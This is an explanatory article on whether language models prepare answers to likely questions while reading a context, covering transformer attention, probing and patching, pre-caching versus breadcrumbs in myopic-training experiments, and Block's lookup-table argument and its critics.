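# Do language models prepare for the task, or store answers to likely questions?

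## How a language model can prepare for a question it has not seen

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by estimating how probable each possible next word is, adding one of them, and repeating. Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference rarely matters here. People often give a model a context, such as a contract, a medical file or a long report, and later ask a question about it. Researchers disagree about how much the model computes during the first step, and in what form.

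Suppose a model reads a warehouse report that lists shipments of 340 crates in March and 410 in April, and also covers staffing, a late delivery and a change of manager. Someone then asks by how much shipments rose, and the model answers 70. The correct answer doesn't show when the model did the subtraction. It may have subtracted on reaching the April figure, before anyone had mentioned a rise. It may have linked the two figures as the same quantity in successive months and subtracted later. Or it may have kept little more than the words and done both steps after the question. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) similarly ask at which position in the text a model does the computation behind its correct answer to an arithmetic problem.

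### Reading from left to right

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer lays a text out as a row of positions, one per word, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each position, each layer computes a list of numbers called the hidden state. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, has 64 layers, and each list is 5,120 numbers long. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, explains that a layer adds to the running hidden state rather than replacing it. The layer adds the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on one position by itself.

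A position can hold information about more than its own word. Take the sequence A B C A B, where the natural continuation is C. In a small two-layer transformer, one attention component copies to each position a trace of the word before it, so the position of C already records that it follows B when the second B appears. Another component then searches for a position with that trace, finds C and raises its probability.

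In attention, every position at each layer produces a key, which serves as a label, and a value, which holds content. A later position produces a query, compares it with all the earlier keys, and takes a mixture of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Keys and values do not change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in a key-value cache and the model does not have to process the context again. *Shared Context Candidate Scoring with Jointly Adapted Readout Networks* (2026) describes a system that encodes a document once with Qwen3.8-27B and then runs up to 16 questions at a time from the stored state, which for this model also includes some recurrent state. Each question still has to go through all 64 layers, so the system avoids rereading the document but still has to process each question in full.

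Each position in the text can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The causal mask enforces this by setting the attention score for every later position to minus infinity, which becomes a weight of zero. Training requires the mask because the model would otherwise copy the next word instead of learning to predict it.

The hidden states over the warehouse report are therefore identical whether the question that follows is about shipments or the new manager. Any preparation they contain can depend only on the report, the text before it, and what the model learned in training about the questions that tend to follow such reports.

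*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models, of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice reading questions. The models averaged 69.3% correct when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. Models whose design lets every position draw on every other showed practically no difference between the two orders. In the reversed order, the models computed their hidden states for the options before they reached the passage, and later positions could use those states but not change them. Ok and Lee then replaced these option states with the ones the same model had computed when the passage came first. Accuracy rose by 6 points on average, recovering part of the loss.

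In the reversed order, the final position could still read both the passage and the options, but it did not recover the lost accuracy in its single pass. These models therefore seem to do much of their useful computation before the last word. The passage positions came after the question and could draw on it, but they did not do this computation either, and accuracy was still about the same as with no passage. In models of this size, putting the question first did not ensure that they did the relevant computation while reading the passage.

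### How later words train earlier positions

A language model learns by predicting the next word at every position in a very large body of text. The loss at each position is a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Training adds up these penalties and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that lowers the total, which is opposite to the gradient.

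Nothing in this objective mentions preparation. It enters because the computation at one position affects more than one penalty. For position *i* in a text of *n* positions:

gradient through position *i* = gradient of the loss at *i* + gradients of the losses at *i*+1, *i*+2, …, *n*

The first term improves the prediction made at *i*. The other terms reach position *i* through the keys and values that later positions took from it, since every attention link that carries information forward also carries a correction back during training. The pseudonymous forum writer janus made the same observation in *how llms are and are not myopic*. If reports in the training text are often followed by questions about change, and the answers are easier to predict when the position of the April figure already holds the difference, then training pushes that position towards computing it. Questions that never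 follow such reports in the training text don't contribute to this push.

Both kinds of correction act on the same hidden state, which has a limited size. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested whether predicting the next word interferes with storing information for later words. They built a transformer with an extra position after every word. The word's own position supplies the lasting keys and values, while the extra position predicts the next word, and its keys and values remain available only for a window of 64 words. At all five sizes they trained, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this design predicted unseen text better than an ordinary transformer. The largest needed 2.6 times fewer training tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 47 billion.

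Some of that gain comes from the extra step of computation that the extra position gives the model. Monea and colleagues therefore trained a version with the extra step but without the separation. It achieved between half and 70% of the improvement in loss on held-out text from the training source, depending on model size, which leaves a smaller but consistent share for the separation itself. So an ordinary hidden state appears to be a compromise between predicting the next token and supplying information to later positions. The experiment cannot show how much of that information is results the model has worked out and how much is a record of what the text contained.

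### Three places for preparation

The hidden states a language model forms while reading are the most obvious place for it to prepare, and the hardest to inspect. The model computes these states anyway, so using them takes no extra computation. But each position gets a fixed number of layers, which limits what the model can work out there.

A model can also write notes before the question arrives, such as a summary, a table of the figures, or a list of expected questions with their answers. Each word it writes takes another full pass through the layers, so notes allow longer chains of computation than reading alone. The warehouse model could write that shipments rose by 70 crates, then read that result from its notes when answering a later question. The notes then become part of the context, with their own hidden states.

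Preparation can also come from further training on the document, often on questions that a model has generated from it. This training changes either the model's weights or a trained cache, a short set of vectors that stands in for the longer document. When the training uses practice questions, an experimenter can check whether a later question was among them. For ordinary hidden states, the nearest equivalent to that list of questions is the entire training text.

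### Probes and causal tests

Anyone can read a model's notes, but finding out what a hidden state holds requires a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. Researchers collect hidden states whose labels they know, fit the classifier on some of them and test it on others. The simplest probes multiply each number in the state by a fitted weight, add up the results and predict the label from the sum.

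Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied how models choose between "a" and "an". English makes this choice by sound, so "an hour" and "a university" both go against the spelling. Kim and Lee fitted a probe to predict whether a word begins with a vowel sound or a consonant sound from its starting vector, the one the model holds before its first layer. They fitted the probe on roughly 9,000 words whose first letter and first sound agree, and tested it only on the exceptions. It classified 41 of 41 correctly for a small Llama model, 39 of 41 for a Qwen model and 49 of 50 for a Gemma model. A rule based on the first letter would have got all of them wrong. The vectors evidently contain some information about pronunciation, although these models learned only from written text.

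A sufficiently flexible probe can learn to sort almost anything, so Barez and colleagues recommend fitting a second probe to random labels and reporting how much better the real one does. Even a clean result shows only that the information is present in the state, and the rest of the model may never use it.

To test whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, researchers run a causal test, in which they change the state and observe whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Two common methods are activation patching, which swaps in a hidden state from a different text, and steering, which shifts the state along a chosen direction. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports a patching experiment with a context followed by a question. The context lists four people, each with a trait, and the model must then complete a sentence naming the tall one. In the first version, the tall person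 is Alice, who is listed first. In the second, Alice and the third person, Chuck, have swapped places, so that Chuck is tall. When the experimenters copied the hidden states at Alice's and Chuck's words from the second version into the first, the model's answer moved towards Chuck. When they did the same at the words for the other two people, whose hidden states also carry information about the person before them, the answer did not move.

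Causal tests can also mislead. A model may hold the same information in two places, so that changing it in only one has no visible effect, and a crude change may disturb more than the experimenter intended.

### Future Lens

The debate about preparation began with an observation in *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a single hidden state holds information about words beyond the next one. The study used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, which continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". It copied the hidden state at "in", the last word before the answer, into a run of the same model on an unrelated, generic prompt. If the second run produced "New York City", the state must have carried more than the word "New".

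This worked only sometimes with handwritten prompts. It worked much better with a short artificial prompt of ten vectors, trained to bring the information out. The best version then matched the model's own choice for the word after next in about 48% of cases. Predicting from simple word-pair statistics alone gave 20.1%. This is the relevant baseline because the second run also receives the word just produced, so it could sometimes predict the next word without using the hidden state, as with "York" after "New". The match was best in the middle layers, whereas information about the immediately following word was clearest at the last layer. Where the model was more than 90% confident, the match reached 95%. The match was no better for multi-word names than for other text, which counts against the idea that the method mainly picks up memorised phrases.

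The finding has limits, some of which Pal and colleagues state. They tested one model, looked no more than four words ahead, and drew their test cases from places where the model had predicted the next word correctly. A word-pair table is also a fairly weak baseline for a reader that uses most of GPT-J's layers. The study covers only words the model was about to produce itself, and preparing those is quite different from working out the answer to a question someone else might ask about a report.

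Later work has added causal evidence, over a short horizon, that a model uses its forecast of a coming word. In the same study of "a" and "an", Kim and Lee applied the Future Lens method at the position where the model chooses the article. In the late layers, the probe's top five guesses included the word after the article about 90% of the time, again in cases the model had predicted correctly. When they shifted the hidden state there along the direction that separates vowel sounds from consonant sounds, the model switched to the other article in 84 to 90% of cases at the best layer.

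Wu and colleagues named two possible explanations for why a hidden state would hold information about later words. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that does not help there but helps at a later one. Breadcrumbs are information computed for the present prediction that also happens to help later ones. The article example fits breadcrumbs better, because the model must forecast the noun immediately to choose between "a" and "an".

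## Stored answers, reusable work and understanding of a task

Pre-caching and breadcrumbs explain why a hidden state might hold information about later words, but not how many later questions that information could help answer. A story with simple arithmetic shows how widely this can vary. Ann has 4 apples, Ben has twice as many as Ann, and Cara has 3 more than Ben. Ben therefore has 8, Cara has 11, and the three of them have 23 in total. A model reads the story, and then someone asks it one question.

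### Four ways to be ready

The model might have the answer from training. If the training text contained this exact story, followed by a question about the total and the answer 23, the model can reproduce 23 without doing any arithmetic. This is lookup of stored answers, in which the model holds a finished answer for one pair of document and question and retrieves it when the pair comes up again. *Representation in large language models*, by the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025), compares such a system to a printed multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and so has no entry for 13 × 12.

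A model can't look up answers about a story that was not in its training text, but it can compute answers to likely questions as it reads. If questions about the total and about Cara's number usually follow such stories, the model computes 23 and 11 and stores them. It computes new answers for each story, but each answer is useful only for the question it was prepared for.

Reusable intermediate results help answer many questions. In this story they are Ben's 8 and Cara's 11, which the model can combine with the 4 in the text. It can then find the total with two additions, and the gap between Cara and Ann with one subtraction. Cara's 11 is a stored answer in a model that can only produce it when someone asks for her number, but an intermediate result in a model that can also subtract 4 from it.

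The most demanding case is a representation that lets the model answer any question in the task. Here the model keeps the fact that Ann has 4 apples together with the relations (Ben has twice as many as Ann, and Cara has 3 more than Ben), and can calculate with them. When asked what the total would be if Ann had 5, it can work out 5, 10 and 13 and add them to get 28. This definition only makes sense once the task is specified. In this example, the task is any question about how many apples these people have, individually, together or compared with one another, including questions that change one of the numbers.

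According to Yetman, an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions. The state carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it makes possible behaviour that holds up when circumstances change a little, and the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. A probe can check the first condition, and a causal test gives evidence about the others. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which helps explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other. A model that holds only 23 and 11 has something closer to directions for two journeys.

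Task-relevant anticipation includes both intermediate results and relations, if the model works them out before the question. But the story states the relations, and the model can still look back at it after the question arrives. A model that prepared nothing could therefore answer every question correctly, if it could do all the arithmetic then.

### What each would score

Suppose there are ten types of question: the total, Cara's number, Ben's number, the sum of each of the three pairs, the difference within each pair, and the total if Ann had 5. In training, half of all questions ask for the total and 30% ask for Cara's number. The other eight types share the remaining 20% equally.

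A model that prepares just the total and Cara's number scores 80% on new stories with the usual questions. It fails on "how many more has Cara than Ann?", where the answer is 7, and on "what would the total be if Ann had 5?", where it is 28. In general, if the stored answers are correct:

accuracy = *S* + *g* × (1 − *S*)

Here *S* is the share of test questions for which the model has a stored answer, and *g* is its success rate when it guesses at the rest. The model scores 80% if *g* is 0 and 82% if *g* is 10%. If the ten types become equally likely, *S* falls to 20%, and the same model scores 20% if *g* is 0 and 28% if *g* is 10%.

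The formula also shows why a model might stop at two answers. Under the usual mix, preparing the total adds 50 points to the score and preparing Cara's number adds 30, but a third answer adds only 2.5. When the types are equally likely, each answer adds 10 points.

The figures below are for new stories and assume that the model never guesses correctly, makes no arithmetic errors and does not go back to the text after the question.

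| What the model keeps | Usual mix of questions | Ten equally likely types | Total if Ann had 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from training stories only | 0% | 0% | none |
| 23 and 11 | 80% | 20% | 23, or a guess |
| 4, 8 and 11 | 97.5% | 90% | 24 |
| 4 and the two relations | 100% | 100% | 28 |

The wrong answers are as useful as the scores. A model that replies 23 has probably repeated its stored total. A reply of 24 suggests that it added 5 to the old 8 and 11, so it had stored Ben's and Cara's numbers but not how they depend on Ann's. On the usual mix, this mistake lowers the score by only 2.5 points, which a test with a few hundred questions could easily miss. Yetman makes a similar point about a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map.

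Real models go back to the text, so *g* is the success rate on every question without a stored answer, whether the model guesses or works out the answer after seeing the question. Suppose a model has only the two stored answers and scores 90% on the ten equally likely types. Solving the formula for *g* gives 87.5%, far too high for guessing. The model must be using some general method, either while reading or after the question arrives.

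### Probability, cost and changed facts

The four cases also predict different effects of question predictability, meaning how probable a question is given the context. If a model prepares finished answers, its accuracy should be high for questions probable enough to be worth preparing and should drop to *g* for the others. If it keeps intermediate results, a rare question can be as easy as a common one. For example, few people ask what Ann and Cara have together, but the answer needs the same 11 as the common question about Cara. If the model keeps the relations, predictability should make no difference. If it uses lookup, accuracy should depend on how often this exact story and question appeared in training, not on how probable the question is after stories in general.

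Rare questions may be harder, which would produce the same drop. Finding Ben's number from the story takes one step of arithmetic, and finding the total takes four. A fair comparison therefore needs common and rare questions with the same number of steps.

A model that prepares finished answers also has to store more of them as the possible questions multiply. With three people in the story, someone could ask for the combined apples of seven different groups, counting each person alone as a group. With 20 people, there are 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, groups. Each added person roughly doubles the number of finished answers to store but adds only one intermediate result. Because a hidden state has a limited size, a model that prepares finished answers should cover a shrinking share of the questions as their variety grows, while a model that prepares each person's number should be affected much less.

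When a fact changes, it matters whether the change comes in the document or in the question. If Ann has 5 apples in the story instead of 4, a model that prepares answers will compute 28 and 13 and get both usual questions right. A model that relies on lookup has no entry for the new story, or may produce 23 because the story looks familiar. If the change comes in the question, the hidden states over the story are already fixed, so anything the model prepared from Ann's 4 apples is out of date and only the relations are still useful.

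Transfer to new questions can also distinguish the cases. Suppose the experimenter now trains the model on a new type of question, such as the difference between Cara and Ann. A model that already computes 8 and 11 as it reads only has to learn the final subtraction, so it should need fewer examples than a model that stores only finished answers. The number of examples also depends on the model's other abilities, so the comparison needs a second model with the same general ability.

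### Degrees of novelty

Researchers often report that a model succeeds on "unseen" questions, and the word can mean several things. From the mildest to the most demanding, with the apples story as the example:

1. A new document has different people or numbers, followed by a familiar question about the total.
2. A new wording asks "how many are there altogether?" where training always had "what is the total?"
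3. A new target asks for Ben's number, when training only ever asked for Cara's.
4. A new question type asks for a comparison or a changed fact, when training only ever asked for amounts.
5. A new task asks for something other than apple counts, such as whether a fourth sentence contradicts the other three.

Exact lookup fails when the document is new. Prepared answers still work with a new document, and with new wording if the model recognises the question as the familiar one, but not with a new target. Intermediate results work for new targets and some new question types, such as comparisons, but not when the facts change. A representation of the relations works for every question type within the task, and it might also help with a new task, though this isn't guaranteed.

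The order is not perfectly strict, because lookup can be approximate. Yetman describes a translator that groups words by the pairs of letters they contain. "Kitty" is not among its stored words, but it shares more letter pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so the translator gives the French for "kitten". This can work because similar words often have similar translations. Approximate lookup of this kind could handle a new wording and still fail on a new document. The story with Ann's 5 apples closely resembles the story with 4, so the lookup would return 23, even though changing one number changes the sum.

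Yetman argues that approximate lookup is compatible with representation, because the groups are themselves learned representations of features of the input. That seems right as a point about what to call them, but the practical difference remains, since grouping by resemblance and calculating from relations lead to different answers for the changed story.

Yetman's evidence against pure lookup is mostly at the mild end of this scale. In one 2023 experiment, researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT only on move lists from the board game Othello, and it made legal moves 99.99% of the time. After retraining on data with a quarter of the possible games missing, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, which a table of memorised games could not do. But every test item required a legal next move, so the experiment shows transfer to new positions without testing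 new types of question.

A second experiment gave a language model 60 examples pairing numerical colour codes with colour names, then tested it on a different part of the colour range. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, against about 13% by chance. When the experimenters rotated all the codes, which made each pairing unfamiliar but kept the distances between colours the same, the model scored 36%. The rotated version is closer to a test of relations between colours, because the model could not rely on familiar pairings, although it still missed the right name about two thirds of the time.

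### Block's table of every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that how a model produces its answers would matter even if it gave right answers at every degree of novelty. He was arguing against a view that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In its strongest form, the view holds that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". On this view, the machine must be able to reply sensibly to everything the judge might have typed, as well as to what the judge did type.

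Block's counterexample is a machine with that capacity and nothing else. Only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour of typing. In his example, a very large team of programmers lists all those in which one party talks sensibly, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types out the next line. After the judge's reply, it finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences, and so on for the hour. The machine passes, but the programmers did all the thinking beforehand, and Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

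He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He compared the machine with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant play is no evidence of his skill. In the apples example, a big enough table could contain 7, 28 and the answers to all other questions about every possible story. The predictions above separate the four cases only on the assumption that the store is limited in size.

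Critics have therefore objected to the size of the table. Block estimated that an hour's test would need some 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, because the view he was attacking is a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That reply works against a definition, but it is little help in finding out what an existing model does.

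*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, takes up that practical question. If three quarters of the darts thrown at random at a board land in a red region, the region is probably large, and we can be more confident of that with more darts. Similarly, a judge can ask a system *k* randomly chosen questions. If at least 75% of the replies are sensible, the probability that the system could handle fewer than half of all possible questions is below *e*^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

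The storage needed to memorise replies to one known set of questions grows in proportion to the set's length, but the storage needed to cover half of all possible conversations grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber put a generous upper limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits on the storage capacity of the universe and assumed that English carries about five bits per word. On these figures, a machine that relied on memorised replies would run out after about 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) later accounted for the time a signal takes to cross such a large store, which lowered the limit to about 27 seconds. For a store one mile in radius that holds a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

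This rules out a complete table as an account of any real model, but it doesn't rule out prepared answers, since 23 and 11 take up almost no room. The sampling argument also depends on where the questions come from. If an experimenter draws them from the usual mix, a model with two prepared answers scores 80%, which is above the 75% mark, and a larger sample only measures that score more precisely. Shieber calls a demonstration a "cooked demo" when the questioner keeps to subjects that the system's makers have prepared for. Onlookers find it convincing, but it shows nothing about general ability. A test with the same mix of questions as the training data has the same fault, even if nobody intended it.

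Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, accepted Block's table but denied that it must be unintelligent. He imagined an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha that runs for only an hour, and so repeats its main loop a limited number of times. A programmer can replace a loop with the same instructions written out repeatedly, as software that speeds up programs often does. Enough steps of this kind turn the program into Block's table, a gigantic tree of "if the judge types this, reply with that". No step changes what the program does, and McDermott found no step at which it could have lost its intelligence.

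The argument shows that an intelligent process can produce a table. It is less clear that the table is intelligent as a result, because Block claims that the way a system produces its replies matters, and the argument's steps change it. Block also held that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by accident, because its processing is so elementary. The disagreement is over whether a system's ability includes the work that went into its store, or only what the system does when it replies.

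A model that reads the problem before the question comes may work out the total in advance. To reach 23 in the ordinary way, it first has to get Ben's 8 and Cara's 11. When the question arrives, it may only look up the total, as Block's machine would, but it did the sum itself a moment earlier. If it memorised the answer from training, whoever wrote the training text did the sum. McDermott agrees with Block that replies people record in advance remain theirs, however long the delay. An experimenter who examined the model only as it answered could not tell a total it had just worked out from one it had memorised.

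Several philosophers have since applied the argument to language models. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, criticised a Microsoft study of GPT for judging the model's intelligence from its outputs and called for research on its internal workings instead. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, treat Block's machine as the null hypothesis, to be assumed until evidence rules it out. They take it seriously because neural networks can memorise the correct responses to millions of items with random labels, where there is no rule to learn. A model that saw the test questions in training is like a student who found the answer key online. Millière and Buckner think language models also blend learned patterns flexibly into new outputs, and so are more than Block's machine.

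A network can also memorise answers early in training and learn to calculate them later. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment with modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised the training sums, then learned a general method for computing the answer, and then lost the memorised part. Finding stored answers in a model at one point in training therefore doesn't show that it will go on relying on them.

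### The limited reasoner

Preparing for likely questions may also be compatible with understanding. Someone who fully understood the apples story and expected four in five questions to be about the total or Cara's number would probably work out those two answers first.

Counting arithmetic steps makes the objection more exact. Starting from the bare story, finding the total takes four steps, finding Cara's number takes two, and the other eight question types take 18 combined. Under the usual mix of questions, the reasoner therefore needs an average of 3.05 steps after the question arrives. If the reasoner can keep only two results in mind while waiting, keeping the finished answers, 23 and 11, cuts the average to about 0.28 steps, while keeping 8 and 11 cuts it only to about 1.23. If the ten types are equally likely, both choices average 1.1 steps.

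They tie because a reasoner who has the relations can also use a finished answer as an intermediate result. For example, subtracting 11 from 23 gives what Ann and Ben have together. Keeping the two likely answers therefore loses nothing here, even if the questions are evenly spread.

So the objection is right that storing likely answers does not show a lack of understanding. Yetman notes that rote memory is central to how human brains work too. Yetman also describes Maha, who is driving home along a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She might get there by using a map of the area in her head, but also by trying every road or following a habit of turning right. Or she might have a good map and still fail because of roadworks. Block adds that human thinking may only put off the explosion of possibilities for long enough to be useful, so a definition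 of intelligence that required a system to avoid it altogether might exclude people.

The objection does not justify failure on the unexpected question. A limited reasoner who kept 23 and 11 can work out in at most four steps that the total would be 28 if Ann had 5. A model that has only those two answers will reply 23 or guess, however much time it has. A model that understands the task should therefore answer unlikely questions more slowly, but with little or no loss of accuracy.

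A transformer complicates this, because it can't spend longer on a hard question within a single pass. A model that had the relations but too few layers to finish the calculation would also get the answer wrong. An experimenter can loosen that limit by letting the model write out its working. If its accuracy on rare questions then rises to match the common ones, the model only needed more time where it had no prepared answer. If accuracy stays low, the objection no longer applies, because the model could not do that part of the task even with more time. Even if accuracy rises, the experiment would not show how much the model had prepared, since a model that had prepared nothing could also reach 28 by writing out its working.

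## Preparation on purpose and preparation as a by-product

A model may have already computed Ben's 8 when a question arrives, for one of two reasons. If the story went on "so Ben has", the model had to double Ann's 4 to predict the next word, 8, and could reuse the result for a later question about the total. But if the story went straight on to Cara, knowing the 8 did not help predict the word "Cara", so if the model computed it there, the work could only help with later predictions.

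Wu and colleagues would call the 8 a breadcrumb if the next word required it, and pre-cached if only a later position can use it. A probe would find the 8 in both cases, so they compared ordinary models with models trained with no reward for helping later positions.

### Two kinds of correction

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so one update to the weights combines the corrections for all of them. To separate these, Wu and colleagues imagine that each position has its own copy of the weights, work out the correction for each copy, and add the results. With ℓⱼ for the loss at position *j* and θᵢ for the copy of the weights at position *i*:

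gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, over all pairs with *j* ≥ *i*

A text of three positions gives six terms. Three link a position to its own loss, and the other three link position 1 to the losses at 2 and 3, and position 2 to the loss at 3. A text of 64 positions gives 64 own-loss terms and 2,016 later-loss terms. The later-loss terms are the ones that encourage pre-caching. Despite their number, their combined gradient stayed smaller than that of the own-loss terms throughout training in a 410-million-weight model from Pythia, a family of open models.

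Myopic training keeps only the own-loss terms. When position 40 reads the hidden states at positions 1 to 39, the software treats them as fixed numbers, so the correction from the loss at 40 can't pass back through them. Position 40 still reads everything it normally would, but its loss has no influence on what the earlier positions learn to compute.

A model is myopic, in Wu and colleagues' definition, if its weights do as well as possible on each position's own prediction, taking the earlier hidden states as given. The myopia gap is then:

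myopia gap = lowest loss of a myopic model − lowest loss of any model of the same design

The gap can't be negative, because the myopic models are among the models in the last term. The breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts a small gap, since the earlier positions would provide nearly everything useful to later ones anyway. A large gap means that the best models pre-cache. The gap depends on the text as well as the transformer's design, so the same design can have a large gap on one kind of text and a small one on another. Wu and colleagues also proved that myopic training arrives at a myopic model under certain conditions, including a loss with a single lowest point. Real networks don't meet that condition, so the measured gaps are estimates.

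### A task that rewards preparation

Wu and colleagues first tested whether a transformer learns to pre-cache when the task clearly calls for it. At each of 64 positions, the model receives a random number *x* and a switch, which is on with probability *p*. The correct output is *x* if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10*x*) over the numbers at the ten previous positions if it is on.

The sine of each number may be needed at any of the next ten positions, but never at its own. If the model computes each sine as the number arrives, it only has to add up ten stored values when the switch is on. If it waits until then, it has to compute all ten sines and their sum at once, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

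They trained two-layer transformers on 30 million sequences for each value of *p*. The losses below are divided by *p* to make them comparable. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

| Probability that the switch is on | Myopic training | Ordinary training | Myopic loss as a multiple of ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.0074 | about 170 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 | about 343 |
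| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 | about 61 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 | about 11 |

At *p* = 0.3 the ordinary model was almost perfect, and the myopic one was barely better than always answering zero. Linear probes showed how the ordinary models got their answers. Before the first layer, the hidden state held only *x*. After the first layer it held the sine for that position's own number but not for earlier ones, and after the second it also held the sum of the earlier sines. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because *x* and sin(10*x*) have almost no linear relationship.

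The row for *p* = 0.01 matters most for questions about a document. The chance that none of the next ten switches is on is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the model computed about nine in ten sines that were never used. Preparing for an improbable use can evidently be worth learning, at least when it takes little computation away from other work, as it did here because most positions only had to copy *x*.

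Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in multiplication. They trained 124-million-weight models with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on 10 million examples. The ordinary model multiplied a four-digit number by an eight-digit one correctly 99% of the time, and the myopic model 26%. The researchers then padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros to a length of ten. A padding zero is easy to predict, which leaves capacity at its position for other computation. The ordinary model did better with the longer padding, while the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%.

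### Small gaps in ordinary text

The gap between ordinary and myopic training was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages, each cut to 64 tokens. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.28 and myopic training 3.40. A version with no access to past hidden states, which had to predict each token from only the one before it, reached 5.33. Access to past hidden states therefore lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept 94% of that improvement. The 0.12 gap in loss means that the myopic model typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability than the ordinary model did.

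The average combines two opposite effects. On text from books, the myopic model was better at the start of the sequence, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but it fell behind as the preceding text grew longer.

To measure how much the ordinary model's next-token prediction suffers from preparing for later positions, they also trained a model that uses the ordinary model's hidden states for earlier positions and only has to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Wu and colleagues take this as further support for breadcrumbs, since GPT-2 seems to give up almost nothing. This is weaker support than the gap itself, because a model with spare capacity can prepare a great deal without predicting the next token any worse. In the sine task, for example, the ordinary model plainly pre-caches, but its loss was close to zero. The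 improvement can't exceed that loss, so the same test would have found almost no sacrifice there either.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. The gap widened with size from the 70-million-weight model upwards, and they concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. janus had reported the same trend a year earlier, from informal runs on models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, but published no figures.

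Training the larger Pythia models from scratch would have needed more data, so Wu and colleagues continued from the published versions, which ordinary training had already shaped. Some pre-caching may have survived the myopic phase, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. But part of the measured gap may also come from damage caused by switching to a new training rule, and larger models could be more sensitive to the switch. The direction of the trend is therefore more convincing than its size. A model with 2.8 billion weights is also small by current standards.

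### Why 64 tokens is too short

These language experiments all used sequences of 64 tokens, which is two or three sentences. They are good evidence about how much a model prepares during one sentence for the next, but a model that reads a contract and then gets a question about clause 14 is in a different situation.

The most obvious problem is that the sequence is too short. If the myopic model falls further behind as the context grows, we can't tell from a gap averaged over 64 positions how far behind it would be after several thousand.

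The average loss can also hide an improvement that matters a lot to people asking questions. Suppose preparation lowers the loss on answers to questions by 2, making the correct token about seven times as probable, and such answers make up one token in 1,000. The average loss would then change by only 0.002, a sixtieth of the gap in GPT-2 and too little to distinguish from noise.

If a later stage of training scores only the answers to questions, the positions over the document have no loss of their own and are trained only by the losses on later tokens. A myopic model would learn nothing at those positions. So a small gap in general text doesn't imply a small gap in a model trained heavily to answer questions about documents. None of the experiments in this section tested that case.

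### How a seemingly useless feature can arise

Comparing losses gives one number for a whole model. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) instead traced where individual features come from. They use "feature" to mean a property that the model encodes along one direction in its hidden state, and they call a feature useless at a given position if a perfect predictor of the next token would not need it there.

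They split the training signal for a feature into three sources:

- **Direct:** the feature helps predict the next token.
- **Pre-cached:** the feature helps predictions at later positions that read this hidden state.
- **Shared:** training changed the weights for reasons that have nothing to do with this hidden state, and the feature appears here because every position uses the same weights.

The apples story illustrates the shared source, which is new. A model that has often had to continue "so Ben has" will have learned weights that multiply when a text gives a multiple. Those weights also run at the end of Ben's sentence in a story that never mentions Ben's number again. The 8 may then appear there even though it doesn't help predict the next word and no later loss ever rewarded it at that position. Myopic training doesn't prevent this, so some of the preparation that remains under myopic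 training is a side effect of shared weights rather than a breadcrumb in the strict sense.

Rofin and colleagues measured the sources by training a model twice, from the same starting weights and with the data in the same order. After the first run, they fitted probes to find the feature's direction. At each step of the second run, they calculated how far each source moved the feature towards its final form.

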